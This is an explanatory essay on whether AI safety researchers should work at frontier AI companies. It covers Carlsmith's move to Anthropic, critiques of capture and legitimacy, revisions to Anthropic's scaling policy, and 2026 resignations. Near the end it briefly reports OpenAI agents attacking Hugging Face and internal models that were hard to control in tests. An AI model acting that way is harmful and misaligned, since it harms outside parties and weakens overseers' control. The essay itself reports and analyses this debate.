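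He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm. An AI company can study alarming behaviour in the most advanced models and publish the results, set an example for the industry, and support regulation with unusual credibility. He thinks Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do these things, and that their benefits outweigh the harm of its part in speeding up the AI race. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, though he warns that one must also imagine what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

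Carlsmith doesn't think his decision depends on winning that argument. An employee of a harmful institution normally adds to the harm by helping it do what it is already doing, but a particular job can reduce the harm. He says he knows safety researchers at places much worse than Anthropic who are right to be there, and he feels the same about people he knows at Anthropic, such as Evan Hubinger. This is an intuition about acquaintances, so it won't persuade anyone who already thinks the community is too easy on its friends.

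Carlsmith concedes that most of the danger probably comes from AI that disobeys its constitution, which good drafting would not fix. He still thinks the drafting matters, because an obedient AI could also cause a catastrophe by following badly chosen instructions, as in the story of King Midas. He agrees that the world needs some way to restrain AI development, but argues that most plans for a pause use the time to make AI safe, so somebody has to work on that too, and that companies can support restraint by sharing evidence of danger. He says he is "mostly just biting the bullet" on the complaint that Anthropic already employs too much of the field's talent, and that this encourages groupthink and makes people reluctant to criticise the company.

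He negotiated over his freedom to write. Anthropic must approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write about anything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He keeps Anthropic's communications staff informed of his plans. He intends to arrange his finances so that neither leaving nor his shares losing their value would cause him hardship. He wrote the essay partly so that nobody would think that by taking the job he was endorsing everything Anthropic does.

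Carlsmith puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and he thinks Anthropic itself has a serious chance of playing an important part in that. He thinks no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and he writes that a wiser world wouldn't let any of them try. The only viable justification he sees for trying is that someone else will do it otherwise. He thinks Anthropic might one day need to drop out of the race on its own, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

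Greg Colbourn, who favours a pause, replied on the EA Forum that all this "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic". Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher, thought Carlsmith and Colbourn disagreed only about how strong the objections were. When Colbourn counted, readers had voted 16 to 3 to disagree with his comment, but had also voted 6 to 3 to disagree with Carlsmith. One reader explained that people could reject both because Colbourn had implied that Carlsmith was rationalising something he knew to be wrong, which is different from saying that the job is a mistake.

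Colbourn made a better point further down the thread, that Carlsmith had compared working at Anthropic with staying out of it but had said little about working against it, for instance as a lobbyist or diplomat for a treaty. Carlsmith wrote that much of his uncertainty was about whether he could do more good elsewhere, and that he wouldn't explain his thinking on it. He may have had good private reasons for that, but it means readers can't check the comparison that mattered most to him.

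### Ellen's case against safety jobs

In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (2024), Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp, argues that even a sincere safety researcher does harm at OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic, and gives four reasons. Safety researchers can't keep up, because other engineers keep making the models more complex and connecting them to more things. Their discoveries help the company sell products or give colleagues ideas for new capabilities. Competition changes the job after they have accepted it, and a manager can tell them to do research they never signed up for. Finally, having people who look serious about safety helps the company recruit idealists, lobby politicians and reassure customers.

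Another objection to working at an AI company is that safety research can also speed up AI development. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a good example. In this method, people rate a model's answers and the company trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop it as a way of controlling AI, but it also made chatbots useful enough to attract far more money. 80,000 Hours accepts that the method arguably sped up the whole field. It still guesses that a lot of alignment research lowers the risk overall, but admits that people disagree strongly about which research has done so. Todd answered that he would be more frightened by a world where AI advanced nearly as fast with no safety research at all.

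The third reason has some support too. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for safety jobs try out for other roles.

The commenter who had argued that someone else would take the job thought the last reason changed nothing, since the replacement would make the company look only slightly less respectable. Ellen replied that this treats a collective decision as an individual one. If 80,000 Hours and other effective altruist organisations stopped recommending the jobs and said why, a whole community would notice, and so might the public. Ellen said he would rather see "less talented sketchy-looking people" take the posts. He saw a worse replacement as partly an advantage, because it would make a reckless company look reckless. The commenter was thinking about what happens inside the company, where a worse replacement has no such advantage.

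In a related EA Forum exchange, a commenter suggested that safety staff could at least act as whistleblowers. Ellen agreed that their presence might turn out to be good overall if some of them had the courage to expose bad practice, but as of February 2024 he hadn't seen that happen.

### Elmore on capture

Holly Elmore objects that people who work at an AI company gradually take on its outlook, which she calls capture. In an EA Forum thread in early 2025, she drew on her earlier work on wild animal welfare, when she had studied whether sympathetic people could join American government agencies, such as the one that manages wildlife, and nudge them when the chance came. After some interviews and a look at historical cases, she decided it was a bad idea, because most recruits would absorb the agency's values before they got their chance and even quite senior officials had little discretion.

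She predicted that out of ten safety-minded researchers who joined an AI company, "generously" one would keep the original purpose. The other nine would stop helping the cause or would add to the problem, and their friends would find it harder to oppose the company. Confidentiality agreements would stop the researchers from sharing what they learned. She thought the movement had already stopped scrutinising Anthropic properly because so many effective altruists worked there.

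One commenter compared jobs at AI companies with jobs in finance, which many effective altruists had taken to earn money for charity. The commenter guessed that far more than a tenth of them had kept their values, but had no data, and admitted that an AI company's aims may conflict with those of effective altruism, while a bank's are merely different. Others said that friends influence each other, or that people could ask their friends to step in if they started to change. Elmore thought this badly underestimated what a few researchers faced at some of the world's most valuable companies.

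Another commenter objected that employees' financial interest in saying that safety research works is a reason not to take their word for it, but isn't evidence that the research fails, and that experts outside the companies are also divided on whether it works. This seems right. The capture argument bears on how far to trust insiders' testimony about their own jobs, but it doesn't show whether the research is any good.

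Those who favour company jobs also take seriously the risk that working there will bend their judgment. Carlsmith felt lucky to have formed and published many of his main views before joining, and he planned to stay in touch with people who see AI differently, but he wouldn't promise that his views would never move closer to his new colleagues'. Todd, a guest on The Cognitive Revolution, said it is suspiciously convenient to conclude that the most useful job in the world is at a famous, fast-growing company that pays very well.

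Even staff who keep their values can be a loss to the institutions where they would otherwise have worked. An EA Forum commenter argued that 80,000 Hours, by approving of company jobs, had drawn away ethically motivated people who might otherwise have accepted academic salaries, and so had weakened universities as independent critics and advisers to governments. Carlsmith's concession about talent partly overlaps with this argument.

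### A worked example

The sum below combines the arguments so far, using invented numbers. They measure, in arbitrary points, how much one safety researcher lowers the risk of catastrophe by taking a job, so a negative total means she raises it.

| Invented input | Hopeful | Doubtful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety work she does | +10 | +10 |
| Safety work her replacement would have done | −4 | −8 |
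| Chance of changing one big decision worth 50 points | +5 (10% chance) | +0.5 (1% chance) |
| AI progress she speeds up, beyond what the replacement would have | −3 | −3 |
| Legitimacy she lends the company | −2 | −4 |
| Total | +6 | −4.5 |

Both columns describe the same researcher, equally good at her job and equally likely to speed up AI. In the doubtful column, the next candidate is nearly as good as she is, managers seldom listen to her, and her reputation is worth more to the company. These assumptions are all plausible. If managers listened to her as often as in the hopeful column, the doubtful column's total would be exactly zero.

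A positive total doesn't justify the job if she could do more good elsewhere. If she could do 8 points of good at a university or a non-profit, she should turn down the hopeful version as well. Carlsmith did not share his own estimate of that number.

As far as the public debate shows, nobody has measured any of these inputs for an actual hire. Elmore's one in ten is a prediction. 80,000 Hours has surveyed the opinions of people it considers experts, but it calls replaceability too hard to model. One of its anonymous advisers estimated that one more researcher speeds up progress by about a six-thousandth, because about 6,000 authors attended a leading machine learning conference in 2021. This assumes that all researchers matter equally and that one researcher's discoveries don't help others make progress. 80,000 Hours is wary of the argument because people could use it to justify unethical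 work.

Todd suspects that people disagree about working at an AI company mainly because they disagree about how likely catastrophe is. Those who think it is very likely and alignment research is hopeless will see a pause as the only option, and company work as a distraction from it or worse. If someone instead thinks that humanity will probably avoid catastrophe and that nobody can stop AI, they will want to improve the odds wherever they can, including at an AI company.

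### What happened to influence at OpenAI

Of the factors in this argument, only influence has something like a track record. The community had sought influence at OpenAI since Karnofsky joined its board in 2017, and by 2023 it seemed to have a good deal. That November, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI voted to fire Sam Altman for alleged dishonesty. Two of the four directors who voted for it, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism. According to 80,000 Hours, employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned and replaced the board. During the struggle, he appeared willing to take the staff to Microsoft, where the non-profit's mission wouldn't bind them.

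The board's power to fire the chief executive, about as much formal influence as anyone can have, was of little use once the staff were ready to leave with him. The episode is less informative about ordinary safety researchers, who ask for smaller things and don't need to win a public fight to get them. It also wasn't a clear test of whether a board can stop a dangerous project, because the board's stated complaint was about honesty.

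In the spring of 2024, several senior members of OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people, resigned and complained of a lack of support. OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of its computing power but reportedly never provided it. It then dissolved the team. Fortune (2024) reported on the exodus of safety researchers that August, and an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

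A public promise of resources evidently hadn't given the team much leverage. But we can't tell from the resignations how things would have gone if the team had never existed, and the insiders' argument depends on that comparison. Members also disagree about how many people left in protest. In the discussion of Shlegeris's post, one commenter thought one or two safety researchers across all the leading companies had quit over poor safety policies. Another counted about six who had criticised OpenAI's recklessness as they left.

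Some former OpenAI employees who stayed silent may have been unable to speak freely. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened to take away departing employees' equity unless they signed agreements not to criticise the company or reveal that the agreements existed. It stopped after a public outcry. The silence of former staff had therefore been very poor evidence that things were fine. This matters a lot for the hope that insiders will raise the alarm, though some silent former employees may have had nothing alarming to tell.

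In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to give up such agreements, create anonymous channels for reporting dangers, and promise not to punish people who went public when those channels failed. William Saunders, who signed the letter, told reporters that he hadn't joined OpenAI to "put things out into the world and see what happens", according to the NZ Herald. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI in 2022 to forecast AI progress, also signed.

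This was close to what Ellen had asked for four months earlier, and insiders had told the public something it didn't know. But every OpenAI signatory who gave a name had already left the company, and the four who still worked there signed anonymously. The signatories also asked for the right to give warnings without giving a specific one, so the letter didn't expose the bad practice Ellen had in mind.

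80,000 Hours is more upbeat. Its web page *What should you do next?* tells company staff that dozens of current and former employees have used their position to shape AI, and gives three examples from OpenAI. Only one involves influence from inside. Employees raised concerns about OpenAI's political activities, and the company responded with clarifications and commitments. The other examples are Jade Leung, who later became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute, and Kokotajlo, who founded a forecasting group and co-wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*. Their careers are a good argument for working at an AI company for a while and then leaving.

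### Staying, and saying that everyone should stop

Some members have proposed a compromise. In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Buteau and Bagiński (2025) argued that AI company employees who privately think the race could end in extinction and would prefer a ban on AGI should say so openly. These employees could keep their jobs while explaining that a saner world would agree not to build such systems until it knew how to do so safely.

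Nate Soares of MIRI backed the idea in the LessWrong discussion. He argued that politicians look to the companies' own scientists for signs of whether the danger is real, and that cheerful interviews about alignment research leave them thinking someone has it under control. He said employees wouldn't need to campaign and could just mention in passing, whenever they spoke in public, that the whole situation was crazy and that stopping would be better.

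Neel Nanda, who leads a safety team at Google DeepMind, doubted that it would work. He said he would be "pretty shocked" if more than 50 employees signed up, out of thousands. He said many safety researchers don't want a ban, and he didn't think one was politically achievable. He also argued that a few less famous names would add little because Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, had already warned the world. Soares conceded that 50 might be hard to reach but thought a dozen respected people at a single company would change what their colleagues felt able to say.

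They also disagreed about the consequences of making such remarks. Nanda expected that someone who kept making them would lose permission to give interviews, and that senior managers might start to see safety researchers in general as troublemakers. Soares replied that a company that punished such a mild statement was using its researchers for show, and that they could do equally good work elsewhere. Another commenter took Nanda's worry as evidence that safety staff at his company had little influence to lose. Nanda answered that a big company is a collection of departments that don't agree with each other, so the press office's caution is weak evidence of whether an engineering team will adopt a safer training method.

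Replies from people at several companies suggest that Nanda was right about the numbers but perhaps too pessimistic about the consequences of speaking out. An Anthropic employee who worked on capabilities wrote that a worldwide moratorium lasting decades would probably be better than the present course, and that saying such things inside Anthropic had done him little harm. He said he would probably quit if large numbers of people at rival companies felt the same way, but he didn't think they did. An OpenAI employee opposed a pause but defended a colleague's right to call for one. A former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind recalled being scared to speak publicly at OpenAI even when he didn't much care about keeping the job.

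In an essay published six weeks later, Carlsmith did most of what Buteau and Bagiński had asked. He showed it to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it, and he started the job as planned. At least one company, then, will hire someone who writes that a wiser world wouldn't let the company build superintelligence. But Carlsmith was already well known, and he settled the terms before he started. A junior researcher with a mortgage may not be able to do that.

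### 80,000 Hours and its job board

Many members first encounter these questions through 80,000 Hours, whose job board presents its listings as ways to tackle the world's biggest problems. In 2023 the board listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic that had no obvious connection with safety. Ellen complained about several of them, including an IT support post at OpenAI and a "Prompt Engineer and Librarian" post at Anthropic, and 80,000 Hours took one down. Benjamin Hilton, who wrote its original guide to working at AI companies, told Ellen in February 2024 that even non-safety roles could be the best career step for some readers.

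OpenAI's troubles that spring changed the advice. In July, a LessWrong moderator who writes as Raemon called for the 80,000 Hours job board to drop the company altogether, accusing it of being manipulative and reckless. The post, *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* (Raemon, 2024), reached 266 karma on the EA Forum. The board's manager replied that he too had lost confidence in OpenAI. He had already cut its listings to information security and direct safety work. He argued that however reckless OpenAI may be, the world is better off if nobody steals its models.

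Raemon asked how 80,000 Hours would notice if OpenAI called a job "alignment" when it was really product work, and thought this was more likely than not true of one current listing. The job board's manager said he was judging by the team descriptions, which he didn't expect to be outright lies, and would reconsider if a team published no relevant safety research within about a year. Another commenter questioned the purpose of the listing, arguing that OpenAI is the most famous AI company in the world, so anyone who learns from a job board that it is hiring probably isn't the rare person who could do good there. The manager made the board's disclaimers more specific and kept the jobs listed.

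In August, 80,000 Hours published a revised guide, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (Koehler, 2024), which explained that the events of the past year had made the organisation more worried about such jobs. Its summary said that "some" roles had high potential to reduce risk, where the earlier version had said "many roles". Its overall recommendation is "it's complicated", but it favours jobs in safety research, security, governance and policies for releasing models safely. It advises readers to avoid most other jobs, including sales, marketing, fundraising and work on more powerful models, unless they feel "awesome" about the company's leadership. It also advises those who join to keep friends and savings outside the company and be ready to quit.

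Todd gave similar advice in 2026. He wanted anyone taking such a job to have a concrete plan that only works from inside the company, and to judge the company by the hard decisions it has made rather than its reputation among friends. He also suggested that they write down in advance what would make them leave, and give the list to a friend willing to be rude to them about it.

The board has since moved further towards AI. In July 2026 it stopped posting mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. 80,000 Hours announced the change in *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), which called the present an "all-hands-on-deck situation" for AI and reported that about 88% of the board's users since 2025 had clicked only or mostly on AI-related jobs anyway. 80,000 Hours announced no change to its listings at the AI companies.

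## Why have some former allies broken with Anthropic?

Many members of the community welcomed Anthropic in 2021 as a more careful alternative to OpenAI. Some of them now accuse it of breaking its promises. Several of those promises were in published policies, so anyone can compare them with what the company did later. The evidence for the best-known promise is mainly people's recollections of conversations with Dario Amodei.

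### The promise not to push the frontier

As these people remember it, Anthropic would build powerful models to study them, but wouldn't advance the frontier by releasing one more capable than any already public. In a March 2024 LessWrong comment, Gwern Branwen, an essayist popular with rationalists, described talking with Amodei at some length in October 2022. He came away thinking that Anthropic would invest heavily in large models, offer the public only its second-best ones, and wait for someone else to move first. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in the company, reportedly had much the same impression.

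The subject came up that month because Anthropic had just released Claude 3 Opus, which it advertised as better than rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-4, on most of the common tests.

The written record is weaker. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, a statement from March 2023, Anthropic wrote that it did not wish to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It also said that it had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research, and released it only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. The statement contains no promise about later models. A month later, TechCrunch reported on Anthropic's pitch to investors for a model ten times as capable as the best AI of the day. In the pitch, Anthropic predicted that the companies training the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. An investor who read that would have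 had little reason to expect Anthropic to stay behind its competitors deliberately.

Amodei probably did say something like what Branwen remembered, since more than one person came away with the same idea. It is much harder to know whether he meant it as a promise or as his plan at the time. October 2022 was a month before ChatGPT came out, when a company gave up far less by holding a model back than it soon would. Still, someone who supported Anthropic because of such a conversation could reasonably feel misled, even if Amodei had only been describing his plans.

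### Samin's case against the company

On 28 November 2025, Mikhail Samin, who campaigns on AI risk, collected the complaints in a long LessWrong post, *Unless its governance changes, Anthropic is untrustworthy*. His main evidence included the conversations about the frontier. He also covered the company's lobbying, its investors and who controls it.

Samin argued that Anthropic lobbied to weaken the kind of regulation it claimed to want. His main example was SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. In July 2024 Anthropic asked legislators to change the bill, in particular so that the state couldn't punish a company before any harm had happened. After they amended it, Amodei wrote to the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. Anthropic's letters are consistent with Anthropic having gutted the bill and then given it lukewarm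 support, but also with its having helped to fix the bill and then backed it when most of the industry didn't. In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a lighter California law.

He was harsher about Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who had warned that New York's RAISE Act could hurt smaller companies. Samin called this a lie, because the bill applied only to the largest developers. Andrew Gounardes, one of the bill's sponsors, was milder, telling TechCrunch that the criticism was mistaken. If Gounardes was right, Clark was wrong about the bill's reach, but that doesn't show that Clark knew it.

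The argument about lobbying resumed a year later, when a bill that Anthropic had drafted leaked. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) judged the bill stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others. Because it would also have overridden a good deal of state law, he thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing.

The complaint about investors relies on a message from Amodei to staff, which Wired obtained in July 2025. He wrote that Anthropic would seek money from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, and that this would probably enrich dictators. He wasn't happy about it, but he said that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. Qatar's state investment fund bought a stake that September. Amodei argued that the Gulf had enormous amounts of capital and that a company without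 it would struggle to stay at the frontier. That argument assumes Anthropic needs to be at the frontier, so it won't persuade anyone who remembers the promise of 2022.

Samin's title refers to Anthropic's governance, which has changed since he wrote. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who own no shares and can appoint directors. Critics doubted the trust's power because a large enough majority of shareholders could change its rules without the trustees' consent, as Anthropic had disclosed. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, it issued one special share carrying 50.1% of the votes. The seven founders control that share through a separate company, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic纳斯达克上市* (2026), a Chinese business article about the listing.

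Outside shareholders therefore can't outvote the founders, which removes one of the more obvious dangers of selling shares to the public. But this doesn't give anyone independent the power to overrule the founders, as some people wanted. Tangermann (2026), citing interviews by The Verge, reports in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* that the trust can still delay or stop the release of a model on safety grounds. But Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute pointed out that the trustees have no say in daily decisions, and a former employee doubted that the trust had "any meaningful power". Ann Lipton, a law professor, said that people either trust the founders and the trust to balance society's interests or they don't.

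Samin also accused Anthropic of silencing former employees, and of the complaints on his list, this one got the clearest answer and the clearest admission. In the summer of 2024, soon after the outcry over OpenAI's exit agreements, Oliver Habryka wrote that Anthropic too had asked departing employees to sign promises not to criticise it, and to keep those promises secret. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on LessWrong within days. He said that Anthropic had never tied such terms to shares people had already earned, as OpenAI had, but that it had routinely put them in severance agreements. He conceded that this conflicted with the company's mission, said it was removing the terms, and told anyone who had signed such an agreement that they were free to say so.

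### Was the post trying to find out the truth?

Richard Ngo, who had left OpenAI by then, wrote the most discussed objection. He agreed that Samin had collected evidence of "various shady things" and that somebody should keep it in one place. But he thought the post was written mainly to lower trust in Anthropic, and much less to work out what was going on there. He wrote that someone inquiring honestly would consider that company leaders sometimes have to change their minds, and would ask how much of the gap between words and actions this explains. They would also specify whether they meant Anthropic was untrustworthy compared with OpenAI, with companies in general, or with an ideal one. He suggested that people treat the post as a list of links and mostly ignore the story around them.

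Samin replied that a conclusion doesn't always need much nuance to be true, and asked for any details he had got wrong. Ngo answered that the whole post was designed as an attack, and gave several examples when Samin pressed him for one. One was the claim that Anthropic was as focused on commercial products as OpenAI. Ngo said this was true in the shallow sense that both companies sell things, but that they might differ greatly in how much staff, computing power and executive time they devoted to products. He couldn't tell whether Samin knew anything about that or had just assumed it.

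Ngo then noted that Samin and another critic he distrusted were both Russian, and wondered whether growing up in Russia had taught them to assume bad faith from people in power. Samin objected to this as an attack on his origins. Another commenter disliked the amateur psychology on all sides and thought it distracted from the practical question of whether to expect Anthropic to keep commitments when it had reasons to break them. Ngo disclosed that he was friends with the founders of a biology company Samin had recently criticised, and that about two-thirds of his wealth was in OpenAI shares.

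The quarrel about manners rests on a disagreement about evidence. Samin wanted Anthropic's employees to consider the incidents together instead of explaining each one away. This can be a strong argument. Suppose there are five incidents, each twice as likely at a dishonest company as at an honest one. If they are independent, together they multiply the odds of dishonesty by 32, even though each has an innocent explanation. But the calculation fails if someone has picked the five worst moments out of several hundred decisions, because any large company would then look dishonest. Ngo said that outsiders underestimate how many things the head of an AI company has to handle, and how easily a fairly trustworthy one will mishandle a few.

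To settle the matter, someone would have to review all the commitments Anthropic has made, including the ones it kept, and do the same for its competitors. Neither Samin nor Ngo did this. Ngo admitted that the community had historically made the opposite mistake of trusting the companies too easily.

### How the scaling policy changed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best evidence for testing the charge of broken promises, because every version is public. Samin complained about the 2024 and 2025 revisions, and the largest change to the policy came three months after his post.

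| Version | What changed |
| --- | --- |
| September 2023 | Anthropic promises not to train or release dangerous models until its safeguards are ready, and to manage its finances so that it can afford a pause. It would loosen these rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI recklessly. |
| October 2024 | The promise to stop remains, but the promise to plan for a pause disappears. Anthropic may now lower its safeguards if a competitor reaches the same level of danger without equivalent ones. |
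| May 2025 | The security standard for more dangerous models no longer has to stop theft by employees who already have access to the systems that handle them. |
| February 2026 | The promise to stop alone disappears. Anthropic would delay only if it thought it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It undertakes to publish safety plans and regular reports on risk. |

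Samin objected that Anthropic hadn't announced some of the 2024 changes, so readers had to find them by comparing documents. The timing of the 2025 change also looked bad, because Anthropic made it about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard. A safety standard is worth less if the company can relax it just before having to meet it. Anthropic did list the 2025 change, though, and it is hard for anyone to protect a secret from the people who work with it every day.

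The change in February 2026 was much bigger. In 2023, supporters had defended the policy as a conditional pause. Now Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, said that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models. Holden Karnofsky, who had joined the company in January 2025, acknowledged pushing for the new version, according to Huxiu, which misdates the change to 2025.

Kaplan argues, much as Scott Alexander did in 2022, that if the careful company stops, a less careful one takes the lead. But this was already widely understood in 2023, and the promise impressed people because it seemed to bind Anthropic even when stopping would hurt. The exception grew over successive versions. At first, only something like a rogue state could have released Anthropic from its rules. Later, any careless competitor could, and by 2026 the general promise was gone.

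People who always thought a pause by one company would be useless can welcome the change as honest, and the new risk reports may prove more useful than a promise nobody expected the company to keep. But people who told PauseAI's supporters that scaling policies would achieve the same thing as a pause have lost their best argument.

### Sharma and Coxon leave

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned on 9 February 2026. In a public letter, he wrote that the world was in peril from a set of connected crises, of which AI was only one. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and at Anthropic, how hard it was to let one's values govern one's actions. He planned to study poetry and become "invisible" for a while.

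Kara (2026), in *Resignation of Mrinank Sharma from Anthropic and the Future of AI Safety*, took Sharma's resignation as a sign that governments and their military demands were starting to override safety work at AI companies. That may well have been happening, but his letter is weak evidence for it because it made no specific accusations against anyone. PC Gamer called the letter "vagueposting" and noted that three other people who had recently left Anthropic, including the safety researcher Dylan Scandinaro, all seemed to be staying in or around the AI industry. Sharma also left two weeks before the new scaling policy came out, so his resignation can't have been a response to its publication, though he may have known it was coming.

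Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher, announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he had resigned. He was not on a safety team. He worked to make AI more capable through pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous quantities of data. After three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, he wrote that neither was acting responsibly. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, an Associated Press report (Huamani, 2026), quotes his charge that the two "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

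By 13 September his announcement had 169 million views, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's 2024 announcement that he was resigning from OpenAI, according to *I Agree With Jacob*, a post on a software developer's blog (paddo, 2026). One person can account for several views, but no earlier resignation over AI safety had drawn nearly as many.

Coxon left Anthropic after only four months. Employees must stay for six months before they own any of their shares, so he left with none, he told Axios' *Scoop*. He still had shares in OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, and could in theory profit if Anthropic lost customers to it. But he had attacked both companies in the same sentence, so it seems unlikely that he was trying to raise OpenAI's value.

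Coxon didn't reveal any wrongdoing, although Axios called him a whistleblower. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with its competitors, but he worried that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which made it easier for people to justify pushing ahead. Remmelt Ellen had hoped in 2024 that an insider would expose bad practice, but Coxon told the public what many of his colleagues already believed.

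*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who had defended scaling policies in 2023 and now led alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Other colleagues called Coxon's posts "broadly accurate", according to paddo. Amodei said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", and then published a plan for continuing to build AI.

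paddo concludes that the two sides had never disagreed about the facts. That goes slightly too far, because whether a company can stop without simply handing the lead to someone worse is partly a factual matter, and they do disagree about that. But Anthropic plainly didn't dispute that the danger was real. This makes the break unusual. A tobacco company's critics had to prove that cigarettes cause cancer, whereas Coxon's employer agreed with him about the disease and kept manufacturing.

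### Was it a campaign?

Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI and has little patience with effective altruists, thought the public had been fooled. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) argued that a long-standing believer in AI doom had joined the companies for ideological reasons, then chosen his moment to go public with help from an experienced network. He rejected the picture of a programmer who took a fresh look at his work and got frightened.

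Goertzel's evidence is mostly about Coxon's past. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that had reportedly received money from two effective altruist funds. The next year he won a scholarship from Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures. The Capital Research Center, which studies foundations' tax filings, put the scholarship at $20,159, though Goertzel calls the exact figure "online gossip". 80,000 Hours had long advised people like Coxon to join AI companies and change them from inside. After he resigned, Coxon told Time magazine that he hoped to do public work like Daniel Kokotajlo's.

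Goertzel is partly right, since Coxon did not discover the danger at Anthropic. He had come across Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school, according to *Who is Jacob Coxon* (2026), a profile that ChinaTechNews republished. Journalists who presented him as a sudden convert were wrong. But Coxon's announcement didn't depend on a conversion. He wrote that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, which is just as true if he already believed it when he was hired.

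The fellowship and the scholarship show that Coxon had connections, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone organised his exit. Thousands of people have received effective altruist money or attended events that effective altruists paid for, and hardly any of them have resigned to an audience of a hundred million. Will DePue, a former colleague, remembered him as a "normal researcher" who understood the risks about as well as his peers did and was never the loudest critic. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought Coxon was "totally unaware" of what was about to happen. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) attributed the reaction to timing. He argued that the public had ignored similar warnings for years but was ready to listen by September 2026, after a run of AI breakthroughs and an incident in which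 OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

Neither Lambert nor Goertzel could know what Coxon was thinking. The announcement itself is better evidence, and it looks rather amateurish for the work of a media machine. Fortune (2026) complained that Coxon didn't answer the most essential question. He mainly urged other researchers to call for "different conditions" instead of putting their heads down. Other people, not Coxon, suggested that readers ring their legislators. An organised campaign with such a large audience would surely have had a bill, a petition or at least a phone number ready.

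He left two months before his shares vested, perhaps because he was sincere and couldn't bear to wait, or perhaps because he calculated that the sacrifice would be good publicity. On balance, the record supports the view that he had long been worried and deliberately made his exit public, but not that the exit was orchestrated. Hubinger and Amodei would have agreed with most of what he wrote even if friends had helped him write it.

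### The day the shares began trading

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. That day more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters, and Coxon spoke to them. The protesters demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more powerful AI without human help. According to Huxiu, Tom Brown, another founder, had presented recursive self-improvement as a selling point for the listing.

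Anthropic closed its first day of trading worth about $1.76 trillion, then slipped towards $1 trillion. It had warned investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, a Fortune article (Nolan, 2026), describes how some prominent people in AI safety had openly broken with the company in the months before the listing. The sharpest quotation is from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. "Anthropic is absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community," he said, adding that many researchers he knew considered it the company most likely "to get everyone killed".

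Anthropic has perhaps the best reputation for safety of any AI company, but people can consider it the most dangerous one without thinking it is careless. If every company's methods would fail on a superintelligence, the most dangerous company is whichever builds one first, and by late 2026 Anthropic was a strong candidate. Adler, who never worked at Anthropic, was passing on other people's opinions without naming them or saying how many there were.

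A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remained "true to our vision" and had sought to create "a race to the top on safety", by showing that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, so that its competitors have to compete on safety too. The strategy is coherent, and the scaling policies that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published after Anthropic's are some evidence for it. But it conflicts with the plan that Branwen remembered, because a company that deliberately stays in second place can't lead its competitors. And if competitors copied Anthropic when it promised to stop, they may also copy it now that it has withdrawn the promise.

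Three former employees and two other people who knew the company also told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to preserve its concern for safety as it grew to more than 5,000 employees. Most of the early staff had come from the AI safety world. A firm that hires thousands of people in a few years can't find them all there, so some dilution was likely whatever the founders intended.

Five days after the listing, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models were safe to release. Both companies had models well beyond the ones they sold, and had found them hard to control in tests. Some employees expected to solve the problem, while others wanted training to stop. Employees were also debating whether to keep the most powerful models for internal use. Anthropic answered that a model isn't safe just because it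 stays inside the company, and that Anthropic might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could delay its releases.

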